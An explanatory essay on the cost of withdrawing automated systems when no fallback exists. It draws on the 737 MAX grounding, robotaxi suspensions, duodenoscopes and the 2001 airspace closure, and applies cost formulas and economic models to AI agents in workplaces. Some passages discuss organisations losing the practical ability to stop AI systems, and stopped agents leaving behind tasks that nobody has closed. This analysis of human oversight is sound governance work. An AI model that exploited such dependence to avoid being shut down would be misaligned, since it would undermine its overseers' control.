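# Human fallback and the cost of withdrawing automation, from aircraft and robotaxis to AI agents

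## What it means to withdraw automation and fall back on people

Automated systems sometimes have to be withdrawn after people have come to rely on them, as when a regulator finds an aircraft type unsafe or a company loses confidence in software it installed a year earlier. Withdrawal means taking all or part of a deployed automated system out of service, whether an authority orders it or the operator chooses to. A fallback is whatever can do the work after withdrawal: people, an older system or version, or a rival system. Much of the experience with withdrawal comes from transport, where passengers usually had another way to travel. AI systems now do some office work too, and it is less clear who or what would do that work if they were withdrawn.

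On Wednesday 13 March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, three days after the type's second fatal crash in five months. The last MAX carrying passengers, a Southwest Airlines flight from Oakland, landed in Newark at about seven that evening. Airlines spent the night moving the jets to storage, Dobush (2019) reported the next morning in *How U.S. Airlines Are Reacting to the Grounding of the Boeing 737*. CBS News' *Air Travelers, Airlines Share Impact Of Grounding Of All 737 MAX Planes* reported that passengers queued for seats on other flights in Miami, where American Airlines concentrated its MAX flights, and that a fault in Southwest's website and app left some customers waiting on the phone. At midday on Thursday, one Southwest MAX was flying empty from Newark to Orlando while the airline tried to cover its MAX flights with other aircraft. Southwest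 had used the MAX for less than five percent of its schedule. It had cancelled 324 flights by late afternoon, though The Points Guy's *How US Airlines Are Dealing With the Grounding of the 737 MAX* attributed many of those to bad weather.

A hypothetical insurer gets a similar order. Its claims department runs on AI agents that read claims, check them against the policy, ask for missing documents and approve routine payments. An engineer revokes the agents' access within minutes. By the next morning new claims are piling up, and the insurer has no ready replacement for the agents. Some of the people who used to assess claims have left the firm. The others have spent two years looking only at the unusual cases that the agents passed on to them, and the old checklists no longer match the software.

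The airlines coped with the grounding of the MAX because they had other aircraft and because the MAX did only a small part of their work. If the cost stayed low mainly because that part was small, the grounding is poor evidence about withdrawing a system that does most of an organisation's work. The insurer may also lack a substitute for its system.

### Forms of withdrawal

The name for a withdrawal depends on the industry and on how much of the system stops. Grounding means barring an aircraft, or a whole type, from flight. Airlines can do this voluntarily, or a government can impose it. Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding* recounts that Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its own MAX 8s and that several other carriers did the same. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), immediately barred US carriers from operating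 these aircraft and barred everyone from operating them in US territory. Special permits allowed flights without passengers, for example to reach a storage base.

The order had no end date. The FAA had seen similarities between the two crashes and was still trying to find out whether they shared a cause. Authorities often have to act in an emergency before they know the cause, so whoever arranges the fallback doesn't know how long it must last.

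A suspension takes away a permit temporarily. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The suspension took effect immediately, and suspensions have no set length, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Authorities in Wuhan, China, suspended Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, after more than 100 of its cars stalled on the city's streets on 31 March 2026, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

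Chinese regulators also stopped issuing new permits nationally, which prevented self-driving companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting pilot projects or entering more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. A freeze like this differs from a withdrawal because cars already in service elsewhere can keep driving. But it limits how much work the technology does, and therefore how much disruption a later withdrawal would cause.

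Some withdrawals cover only certain uses, and either a regulator or the operator can make them. The California DMV barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance.

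In a recall, a manufacturer calls back units it has sold in order to repair or replace them. A phase-out is slower. The operator retires the system over a planned period and gradually transfers its work. This is the easiest form of withdrawal to manage because, unlike an emergency order, it gives the operator time to build a fallback that did not exist at the start.

### Being able to stop a system and being able to afford it

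Stopping the machines was the easy part of the transport cases. Airlines parked their aircraft, and Cruise could keep its driverless cars off the road. The FAA's order made an exception for a MAX already in flight, which could continue to its soonest planned landing. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to do it automatically. Her example of a process that someone has to stabilise instead was an aircraft in the air.

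Whether anyone can afford to withdraw automation depends on the cost, which is the value of the work that goes undone, or is done worse, while the system is off. The cost rises with the system's share, the fraction of the service it was performing, and falls with coverage, the fraction of the system's work that the fallback does on a given day.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI might contribute to catastrophe, write that people who say a dangerous system has an off switch are assuming three things. Someone must identify the danger in time, it must sit in components people can reach, and stopping it must not create an even greater hazard. The insurer can easily find its agents and cut them off, but doing so could leave a policyholder with a flooded kitchen waiting for a payment. A manager who foresees that problem has a reason to leave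 the agents running, even when able to stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki expect people to face this kind of pressure even when they have the technical ability to shut a system down.

### What took over in the transport cases

When the 737 MAX was grounded, the fallback was an older version of the same product, flown by crews who had been flying that kind of aircraft all along. Investigators later traced the MAX crashes largely to flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down on a false sensor reading. After the grounding, nobody did MCAS's work by hand. Pilots who had flown the MAX moved to other aircraft, most obviously the older 737s that made up nearly all of Southwest's fleet. Southwest Airlines (2019) counted 34 MAX 8s among more than 750 Boeing 737s.

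This limits what we can learn about AI from the case. In a human fallback, people do the work without the withdrawn system. Its weak point is that they may no longer be able to, and the grounding hardly tested whether they could.

Robotaxis come closer to a direct replacement, because a human driver would do exactly what the software had been doing. The Cruise suspension left the company's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, as CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* noted, and Courthouse News reported that Cruise could still run taxis with drivers. Passengers also had Waymo, which had won regulatory approval in the same year and was not covered by the order. Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, said its service was running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but that was less help to passengers stranded in Wuhan,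 who would most likely have looked for a car with a driver. Waymo's freeway ban was milder still, because cars barred from the freeway can still take slower streets, which makes the system part of its own fallback.

A rival or sister product can replace a withdrawn system only if it does not have the same defect. A defect present in both the withdrawn system and its likely replacements is a shared fault. Both crashed aircraft were 737-8s, but the FAA's order also covered the larger 737-9 because the two designs were nearly identical. An airline with both models could not swap one for the other. The order did not cover older 737s because they were different enough.

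### AI agents and the workflows around them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction between steps. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which produces text in response to text. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an insurance policy covers storm damage gets an answer and decides what to do with it. An agent using the same model can open the claim, look up the policy in a database, compare the two, ask the customer for a photograph, wait for the reply and release the payment. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because the surrounding software supplies the tools and memory and lets the model keep working, autonomy is a property of the whole deployment rather than a fixed property of the model.

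At first, a firm may replace a clerk with an agent in an existing process. Removing the agent is then fairly simple, provided there is still a clerk. It becomes harder once the firm rearranges the process around the agent. The firm may make changes that are sensible while the agent is running, such as dropping forms that only people needed, setting response times that only software can meet, and connecting other programs that wait for the agent's output.

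There is some evidence that the firms that gain most from AI fundamentally redesign their workflows rather than insert AI into existing ones. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found this in *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, among the roughly 6 percent of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit. In the same survey, published in August 2026, 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 percent.

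The survey does not measure what share of the work agents do, because a respondent can answer yes when agents are spreading through a single department. Official British figures suggest a slower change. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 18 percent of businesses with ten or more employees were using large language models for any purpose in June 2026, and inferred that AI had so far done fairly little to transform most of the firms that had adopted it. For many companies, then, switching off the agents today might resemble grounding the MAX, an annoyance that affects a small part of the operation. The insurer with the redesigned claims department is a less common case, though McKinsey presents that kind of redesign as a lesson for other companies.

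### Deskilling and the ironies of automation

Deskilling is the loss of a person's or organisation's ability to do a task because a machine has been doing it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of how this happens. She mainly studied process-plant control rooms, where an automatic system keeps temperatures and flows at their targets while a human operator watches. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

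Taking over requires skills that operators don't use while the automation is running. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Since physical skills deteriorate without use, a former expert who has been monitoring the automation may now perform like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant and the usual actions may not work, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload.

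Operators lose knowledge as well as manual skill when they don't use it. Bainbridge compared rarely used knowledge to a school subject that someone passed and never thought about again. She doubted that classroom teaching could make up for this, because operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Operators on manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

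In 1983, former manual operators monitored the automated plants, and Bainbridge noted a concern that these systems relied on skills which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A fallback to manual control may therefore look sound for years and then disappear as people retire. She also saw that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

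*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Bainbridge's paper is still an argument supported by scattered studies, and it gives no rate of skill decay, which has to come from experiments on skill loss. Her points about long-term knowledge and generations apply to an office, but the time pressure does not, since a claims assessor can read the file before acting. The office is worse off in one respect, because Bainbridge's operator, however rusty, was still at the console, while the people who used to do the office work may have left.

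### Legal authority without a workable alternative

Recent writing on AI extends this from the individual operator to the whole organisation. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They propose testing "whether delegation remains reversible in practice", rather than whether people have a nominal right to reverse it. They do not regard this outcome as inevitable, and they suggest that independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures would make stopping easier. Their analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how many organisations are in this position.

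In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) considers what happens after a system is switched off. He objects to treating withdrawal as a technical shutdown that returns the organisation to its earlier state. The workflow that grew up around the system often remains, including its categories, checklists and rules about who passes what to whom. Human judgement may also have weakened in the meantime, and removing the software does not restore it. Frimpong rightly separates these two effects, because a firm could restore its old procedures exactly and still have no one who could follow them well.

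Frimpong's evidence is weaker than his argument, as he partly acknowledges. One of his cases is an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to mark down women's applications. No independent account shows what happened to Amazon's hiring afterwards, and Frimpong says that any lasting effect is an inference. His other case is the algorithm that Dutch tax authorities used to flag childcare benefit claims for fraud, which a parliamentary inquiry examined. But the record he draws on concerns some 26,000 wrongly accused families and their slow compensation, which is a different problem from an office being unable to assess claims without its algorithm.

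## How the lack of a substitute raises the cost of an order

An insurer that has just shut off its AI claims agents can roughly estimate the cost if it knows the value of its claims service, the share of the work the agents did and how much of that share people can take over, and can guess how long the agents will be off. An authority considering a withdrawal order needs the same figures, because they determine how sure it should be of a defect before it acts.

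### Pricing a withdrawal

Let V be the value of the whole service on an ordinary day and s the system's share of it, so that withdrawal puts V·s of work at risk each day. On day t the fallback covers a fraction r(t) of that work, and the rest, 1 − r(t), goes undone. The covered work has a cost too, because overtime, slower service and extra mistakes use up a further fraction k of its value. One day out of service therefore costs V·s·[1 − r(t) + k·r(t)]. The whole withdrawal costs the sum of this over the T days it lasts, plus a one-off cost F for the switch itself, such as flying aircraft to storage or retraining staff:

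C = F + Σ V·s·[1 − r(t) + k·r(t)], summed from t = 1 to t = T

Covering the work only helps while k is below 1, because above that the organisation would lose less by leaving the work undone. The formula also treats undone work as lost for good, which overstates the loss for a claim that can wait a week and understates it for a patient who can't.

A hypothetical service produces work worth 100 a day, and its automated system is withdrawn for 100 days. In the first case, the system did 5 percent of the work, the fallback covers 80 percent of that share at an extra cost of 20 percent, and switching is free. Of the 5 units of work affected each day, one goes undone and the other four cost an extra 0.8 in total. The daily loss is 1.8, so the total loss is 180, compared with the 10,000 the service would normally have produced over the 100 days.

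In the second case the system did 80 percent of the work, so 80 units are at risk each day. People cover an average of 30 percent of them, perhaps because coverage starts at zero and climbs steadily to 60 percent as they relearn the job. They do 24 units a day at an extra cost of 50 percent, or 12, and leave 56 undone. The cost is therefore 68 a day, or 6,800 over the period, and switching adds 500, for a total of 7,300.

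The second withdrawal costs about forty times as much as the first, mostly because its share is larger. Raising the share alone in the first case from 5 to 80 percent multiplies the cost by 16, to 2,880. Keeping the share at 5 percent but using the second case's poor fallback and switching cost raises the cost only to 925.

Even this understates the effect of the share, because coverage depends on it. The fallback in the second case covers only 30 percent of the work, but that is 24 units a day, six times the 4 units covered in the first. If the second organisation had only 4 units of spare capacity, its coverage would be 5 percent. The same fallback can be ample for a small system, as other aircraft were for the 737 MAX, and almost useless for a large one.

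### How much evidence an authority needs

Suppose the authority puts the probability of a defect at p, and a defect would do harm worth H over the period if the system stayed in service. Leaving the system running then has an expected cost of p·H, while withdrawing it costs C whether or not there is a defect. An authority that weighs only these costs should withdraw the system when p is greater than C/H.

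If H is 10,000, the threshold is 1.8 percent in the first case and 73 percent in the second. The table also shows the two mixed cases.

| Case | Share | Coverage | Extra cost of covered work | Switching cost | Total cost | Probability of a defect needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small share, good fallback | 5% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 180 | 1.8% |
| Small share, poor fallback | 5% | 30% | 50% | 500 | 925 | 9.3% |
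| Large share, good fallback | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 2,880 | 28.8% |
| Large share, poor fallback | 80% | 30% | 50% | 500 | 7,300 | 73% |

An authority that thinks a defect 50 percent likely should withdraw any of the first three systems but leave the fourth in service. If the defect would do less than 7,300 of harm, withdrawing the fourth system on these terms would not be justified even if the authority were certain of the defect.

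The fallback may also cause harm. Passengers who drive because an airline has cancelled their flight risk a road accident, and a tired claims assessor may refuse people who should have been paid. If this harm comes to B, the threshold becomes (C + B)/H. With B at 500, it rises from 1.8 to 6.8 percent in the first case and from 73 to 78 percent in the second, so the proportional increase is greatest when C is small. A fault that the fallback shares with the automation also raises the threshold, because H should include only the harm that withdrawal prevents.

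Stopping a system can itself cause damage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt dangerous activity, describes a freight train that an engineer had parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, and 47 people died. Similarly, cutting the power to a process plant mid-reaction can cause the release that the operator wanted to avoid. Perez sees a similar risk with AI agents, which when stopped can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. Somebody has to find and close these, which adds to F.

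### Choices that become harder to reverse

Earlier choices largely fix the share and the coverage by the day of the order. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines choices of this kind for wild land that someone wants to develop. It shows that when development is permanent and people can expect to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, even for someone with no particular dislike of risk.

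Suppose building on a valley today is worth 10. Left wild, the valley has a 30 percent chance of turning out to be worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 9 on average. An owner who had to make a final decision today would build. But if a year-long survey costing 1 would show what the wild valley is worth, the owner could wait, then keep it wild if it is worth 30 and build if it isn't. That plan is worth 16 on average, or 15 after paying for the survey. The information therefore adds 6 before the survey's cost, but it is useless if the owner has already built.

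Economists call this reason to wait quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to learn. If any of the three is missing, this reason doesn't apply.

When a firm adopts AI agents, letting the claims assessors go is usually harder to reverse than switching on the agents. Suppose the firm has reached a share of 80 percent but has kept enough people for the good fallback in the table. Withdrawing the agents would then cost it 2,880 instead of 7,300. If the chance of having to withdraw them is 20 percent, keeping those people is worth about 880 in expectation, before subtracting what they cost. A manager who compares only the wages saved with the work the agents do will miss this amount.

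Withdrawal can also be hard to reverse, and in that case the argument for keeping options open counts against withdrawing. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A court blocked it, faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, and the department issued a second order to the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An authority should consider such lasting losses even when it expects to lift its order in six months.

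The British scholar David Collingridge described the wider problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), as quoted by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much part of the economy and society that it is extremely difficult to control.

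The two invented cases could describe the same system a few years apart. At first the system does 5 percent of the work, and the authority needs at least a 1.8 percent probability of a serious defect to act. Few people have used the system and little has gone wrong, so the authority puts the probability at 1 percent. Later the system does 80 percent of the work, and after many incidents the authority puts the probability at 50 percent. But the threshold has risen to 73 percent, so the authority still has no reason to act.

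This outcome occurs only if the share and the loss of the fallback grow faster than the evidence, which is not inevitable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable and wanted governance that adapts to new evidence. In the table, an organisation that keeps coverage high holds the later threshold at 28.8 percent, so evidence of 50 percent would be more than enough.

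### Economic models of AI adoption with no way back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of how fast a society should adopt AI when adoption may be irreversible. The model economy has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. Sectors that have adopted it would then want to switch back, but each has some chance of being unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that secondary schools that adopt chatbots may be unable to go back even if the chatbots prove to harm learning.

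A social planner in this model adopts the new technology in a sector when today's gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the current rate at which a disaster might arrive, times the probability of being stuck with the technology, times the cost of being stuck. If the probability of being stuck were zero, the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it outperformed the old one, however harmful it might turn out to be, because the planner could always go back. Because the planner might get stuck, it starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds others as years pass without one.

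In their worked example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, half of the adopting sectors would be stuck with the new technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because its misuse does more damage and because, with faster growth ahead, a short delay loses relatively little.

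Those dates depend heavily on the chance of being stuck. Lowering it from a half to a tenth, and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged, brings full adoption in the slower-growing case forward to about 22 years. On this reasoning, a usable fallback is a reason to adopt AI sooner, and AI's advocates could argue this as readily as its critics.

Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts. They got the 20 percent figure by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI. The model assumes that the planner is indifferent to risk and that the chance of being stuck is the same after one year of use as after twenty. Private firms in the model pay for only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology faster than the planner would. The most disputed assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes,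 whether or not anyone is using the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption. In his two-period model, harms come to light only through use, and wider use reveals them more reliably. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful technology does damage of 3, and the planner gives the second period 90 percent of the weight of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile up to a 33 percent probability of harm. If the planner can learn from use and then abandon the technology, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 49 percent, because harm discovered in the first period can be avoided in the second. If the planner can learn but can't abandon the technology, that limit falls to about 21 percent.

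Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about whether delay teaches anything, but in both models the case for moving fast is stronger when adoption can be reversed. Which view of learning is more realistic probably depends on the danger. A laboratory test may show that an agent can be tricked into approving false claims, but it is less likely to show that a claims department forgets how to assess claims, because that takes years of actual use.

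In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both kinds of learning and assume complete irreversibility, so the scale of the technology can never fall. They find that the best protection against a developer whose interests differ from society's is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. Slower growth now preserves the option to halt later. But a halt in their model only stops further growth, like China's freeze on new robotaxi permits, and doesn't withdraw technology already in use.

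None of these models explains why people can't go back to working without AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) offers one explanation. In its model, people work either from their own skill or with AI, and they tend to copy whoever is doing better. Skill grows with practice and erodes when people rely on AI. If an expert's work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, the population returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32, in one of the paper's main examples. This is because the first people to go back have little skill left, so others have no reason to copy them. The threshold rises to 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast, but it doesn't depend on how quickly they lost the skill.

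Lambiotte chose these rates to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them. He also models people drifting back by choice, whereas an order would make everyone stop at once. In the cost formula, the lost skill would then mean low coverage in the first weeks, and coverage would be lower the longer people had used the system. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, reaches a similar result for the ability to explore and diagnose problems. Once that ability falls below a tipping point, it does not recover when AI use falls again, and someone has to rebuild it deliberately. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), however, differences between individuals weaken the lock-in, because some people stay highly skilled while others become dependent. A firm with this mix of skills could run a partial fallback with its few remaining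 experts if it knows who they are.

### Regulators with nothing to switch to

If the cost formula describes how authorities behave, they should hesitate to withdraw a product that has no substitute, even when they are sure it is dangerous. Medical regulation offers a way to test this, since the calculation is the same even though the products are not automated systems.

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that a doctor passes through the mouth to the upper small intestine, usually to treat blocked bile or pancreatic ducts in a procedure called ERCP. Hospitals clean and reuse the tubes. In February 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in *Design of Endoscopic Retrograde Cholangiopancreatography (ERCP) Duodenoscopes May Impede Effective Cleaning* that the devices were hard to disinfect. According to Becker's ASC Review, the FDA had received 75 reports linking 135 patients to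 possible infection from cleaned devices.

The FDA left the duodenoscopes in use, and in March it told doctors not to cancel procedures that patients needed. One model, made by Olympus, lacked the agency's clearance for sale. Banning only that model would not have solved the problem, because the FDA had found infections with devices from all three manufacturers, according to the American College of Gastroenterology's notice to its members, *Updated Information for Healthcare Providers Regarding Duodenoscopes*.

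The human fallback was surgery. ASGE (2019), the American society of doctors who perform endoscopies, wrote that ERCP was potentially life-saving for nearly 700,000 patients a year and spared them more invasive treatment. It called withdrawing the instruments "simply not feasible". ASGE's members earn their living from such procedures, so it had an interest in the outcome, but FDA (2019) similarly said that removing the instruments too quickly could create a shortage and keep patients from a procedure that often saves lives. The defect was already established by then. Withdrawal would have done more harm than infection, so more evidence of infection would have mattered only if it changed the estimate of how much harm infection did.

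Instead the agency worked on making the devices less dangerous. In August 2015 it recommended extra cleaning measures in *Supplemental Measures to Enhance Duodenoscope Reprocessing*. In October the FDA ordered all three manufacturers to study contamination in real use. In 2019 it recommended that hospitals move to newer designs, many with disposable parts. 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff, reported that one newer model had a contamination rate of 0.5 percent, compared with as much as 6 percent for older ones, though contamination does not always lead to infection. Manufacturers have since stopped marketing the older type in the United States, according to the FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety*, which tells hospitals to replace those they still have.

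The old devices left the market once there was a replacement. *FDA Probe Into Patient Infections Over Contaminated Duodenoscopes Hits Turning Point* (Mulero, 2019) reports that the FDA had known of a possible link between the devices and resistant bacteria since 2013. The shortage was a good reason to keep the devices in use, but also a reason to replace them quickly. Patients were exposed to the risk for six years before the agency recommended switching designs.

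The FDA has compromised differently on imported drugs. It can bar a foreign factory from shipping to the United States, and since 2013 it has barred many, mostly in India, after inspectors found contaminated drugs and falsified records. But the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the agency had let more than 20 of these factories keep sending certain products, to prevent shortages. ProPublica identified more than 150 exempted drugs or ingredients, which other suppliers supposedly could not provide. The ban still applied to the factories' other products.

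One manufacturer's account supports that explanation. In 2023 the FDA barred two Intas factories but at the same time granted them more than 50 exemptions. Intas told ProPublica that it never shipped some of the exempted drugs because the FDA had found other suppliers. The company would not give details, and outsiders could not check whether each exempted drug was really at risk of a shortage. ProPublica reported that US senators later asked the agency how it defined a shortage and what market share each exempted drug had. The public did not have this information, which corresponds to the coverage and the share in the cost formula.

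The FDA also had no estimate of the harm that drugs exempted from the ban might have caused. It required manufacturers to carry out additional quality checks before shipping, and officials said they believed the drugs were safe. But ProPublica found that the agency did not routinely test the drugs or actively track whether they had harmed anyone, so nobody can say whether the exemptions were right. The exemptions also weakened the pressure to improve. When inspectors returned in June 2025 to a Sun Pharma factory that had alarmed them 11 years earlier, they recorded nearly the same failings. The FDA kept both the ban and the exemptions, ProPublica reported.

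Prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005 with the accounting firm KPMG, which had sold abusive tax shelters. In 2002, a court had convicted Arthur Andersen, then one of five large accounting firms, of destroying documents related to the energy company Enron. Its clients left and about 28,000 people lost their jobs, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors worried that convicting KPMG would leave companies with one fewer major auditor, CFO reported. They deferred the prosecution, and KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and adopted stricter standards for its tax business, according to Compliance Week. Andersen's clients had been able to turn to four other large firms, but KPMG's would have had only three. When there are few suppliers, each one removed makes removing the next more disruptive,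 however strong the evidence against it.

### The closure of US airspace in 2001

On 11 September 2001, US authorities shut down commercial and private air travel, which had no substitute for most long journeys. Hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and nobody on the ground knew how many other aircraft they had taken. The FAA ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport as soon as practical. More than 4,500 were in the air, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021), and by 12:16 p.m. no commercial or private flights remained in the sky. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) reported that controllers sent 120 flights arriving from overseas to Canada.

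In the formula, the share was 100 percent and coverage was close to zero. Warwick reported that the airlines' trade association put the cost of what it counted as a four-day halt at $1.36 billion for the major US carriers and another $300 million for cargo and other carriers. These figures exclude passengers' losses. The authorities accepted the losses because they feared more attacks like the ones they had just seen, and H was so large that even a small probability of another attack was enough to justify the order. They also expected to reopen the airspace soon, and the Secretary of Transportation did so on the morning of 13 September. A hundred days at the same daily rate would have cost the major carriers $34 billion, and it is hard to believe that any government would have kept the order in force that long on the same evidence.

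Congress moved much of the loss from the airlines to taxpayers. It offered $5 billion in payments and $10 billion in loan guarantees, and the Department of Transportation wrote rules to compensate carriers for losses from both the order and the attacks. Few operators can count on such help, and the officials who closed the airspace acted before it was available.

Private pilots waited longer than the airlines to fly again. Those flying by sight, without instrument guidance from controllers, stayed on the ground for weeks, and businesses at small airports lost an estimated $400 million, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Security officials may have thought these flights were harder to watch. But keeping them grounded also disrupted far fewer journeys than keeping the airlines grounded would have, so the government could stay cautious about them for longer.

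## How airlines covered for grounded aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for far longer than the airlines were in September 2001, but each day cost them much less because they could keep flying their other aircraft. In the two crashes, which killed 346 people, neither crew could overcome the MCAS software once it had forced the nose down, according to the aviation magazine Flying. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, about 20 months after issuing it. In that time, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), Boeing redesigned the software to rely on two flight control computers at once. The FAA tested and audited the new version, flew the modified aircraft and set new minimum training for pilots.

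In March 2019 airlines expected the grounding of the 737 MAX to last six to eight weeks, according to the trade publisher HMG Aerospace. A month later, the Chicago Tribune's *How Boeing 737 Max's grounding hits airlines and passengers* reported that American Airlines was confident of flying the MAX again before 19 August. In June FAA test pilots found another problem in a simulator, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would end in the middle of that year. With each delay, the airlines had to extend arrangements they had made for a few weeks.

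### Finding other aircraft and other seats

The quickest substitutes were the few spare aircraft that airlines keep for breakdowns. United Airlines had only 40 MAX flights a day to cover, and it said at first that spare aircraft and rebooking would be enough to avoid significant disruption. But a spare that is covering for a MAX can't also cover for the next breakdown. Airlines freed more aircraft by postponing voluntary maintenance, the Chicago Tribune reported, and United put off installing Wi-Fi. They would still have to do that work eventually, which would take aircraft out of service later in the year.

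Larger aircraft could carry the passengers of more than one flight. American had been flying the MAX to Quito, Ecuador, twice a day. It cancelled one of those flights and used a bigger Boeing 757 for the other, according to The Points Guy. United put its big 777s and 787s on routes such as San Francisco to Maui, but said such changes were getting harder as summer approached.

Southwest deferred seven of the 18 aircraft retirements it had planned for 2019 to make up part of the shortfall, according to its annual results (Southwest Airlines, 2020). The older jets burn more fuel, but the effect across the whole fleet was small. The airline flew 0.8 percent fewer seat-miles per gallon in 2019, mainly because it had lost its most efficient aircraft. In the cost formula, the extra fuel is part of the extra cost of covered work, and it was minor compared with the cost of the flights that nobody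 covered.

Renting replacement aircraft looked cheap for any one airline. Porter (2019), in *With Boeing 737 Max Grounding, Airlines Expect a Short-Term Hit on Flying*, reported an analyst's estimate that a used replacement would cost about $250,000 a month, or $8.5 million a month for all 34 of Southwest's MAX jets. Southwest lost about ten times as much per month, though part of that loss came from new jets that Boeing never delivered. The obstacle to renting was probably a shortage of aircraft. Authorities had grounded more than 350 MAX jets around the world, so every operator was looking for substitutes at once, and there were not enough used or parked aircraft to replace all the grounded jets.

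When airlines could not cover a flight, its passengers moved to other flights, mostly with the same airline, and airlines chose which flights to cancel with this in mind. American tried to cancel only on routes it flew several times a day. Ryanair, which had more MAX jets on order than any other European airline, cut its scheduled flights from London to Edinburgh by 85 percent within three weeks, according to The Economist's *Airlines may be underestimating the cost of the 737 MAX groundings*. Margins on the route were thin, and travellers could take a train or fly with a competitor. In the United States, some passengers moved to Delta, which flew no MAX jets, but Delta's chief executive described the benefit as small.

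### Why the pilots could switch

Pilots need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large aircraft. The MAX shares its rating with earlier 737s, so a pilot taken off a MAX flight could fly an older 737 the next day without retraining. Lost manual flying skill was hardly a factor, because the pilots had kept flying both aircraft. United's 777s and 787s needed crews qualified for those types.

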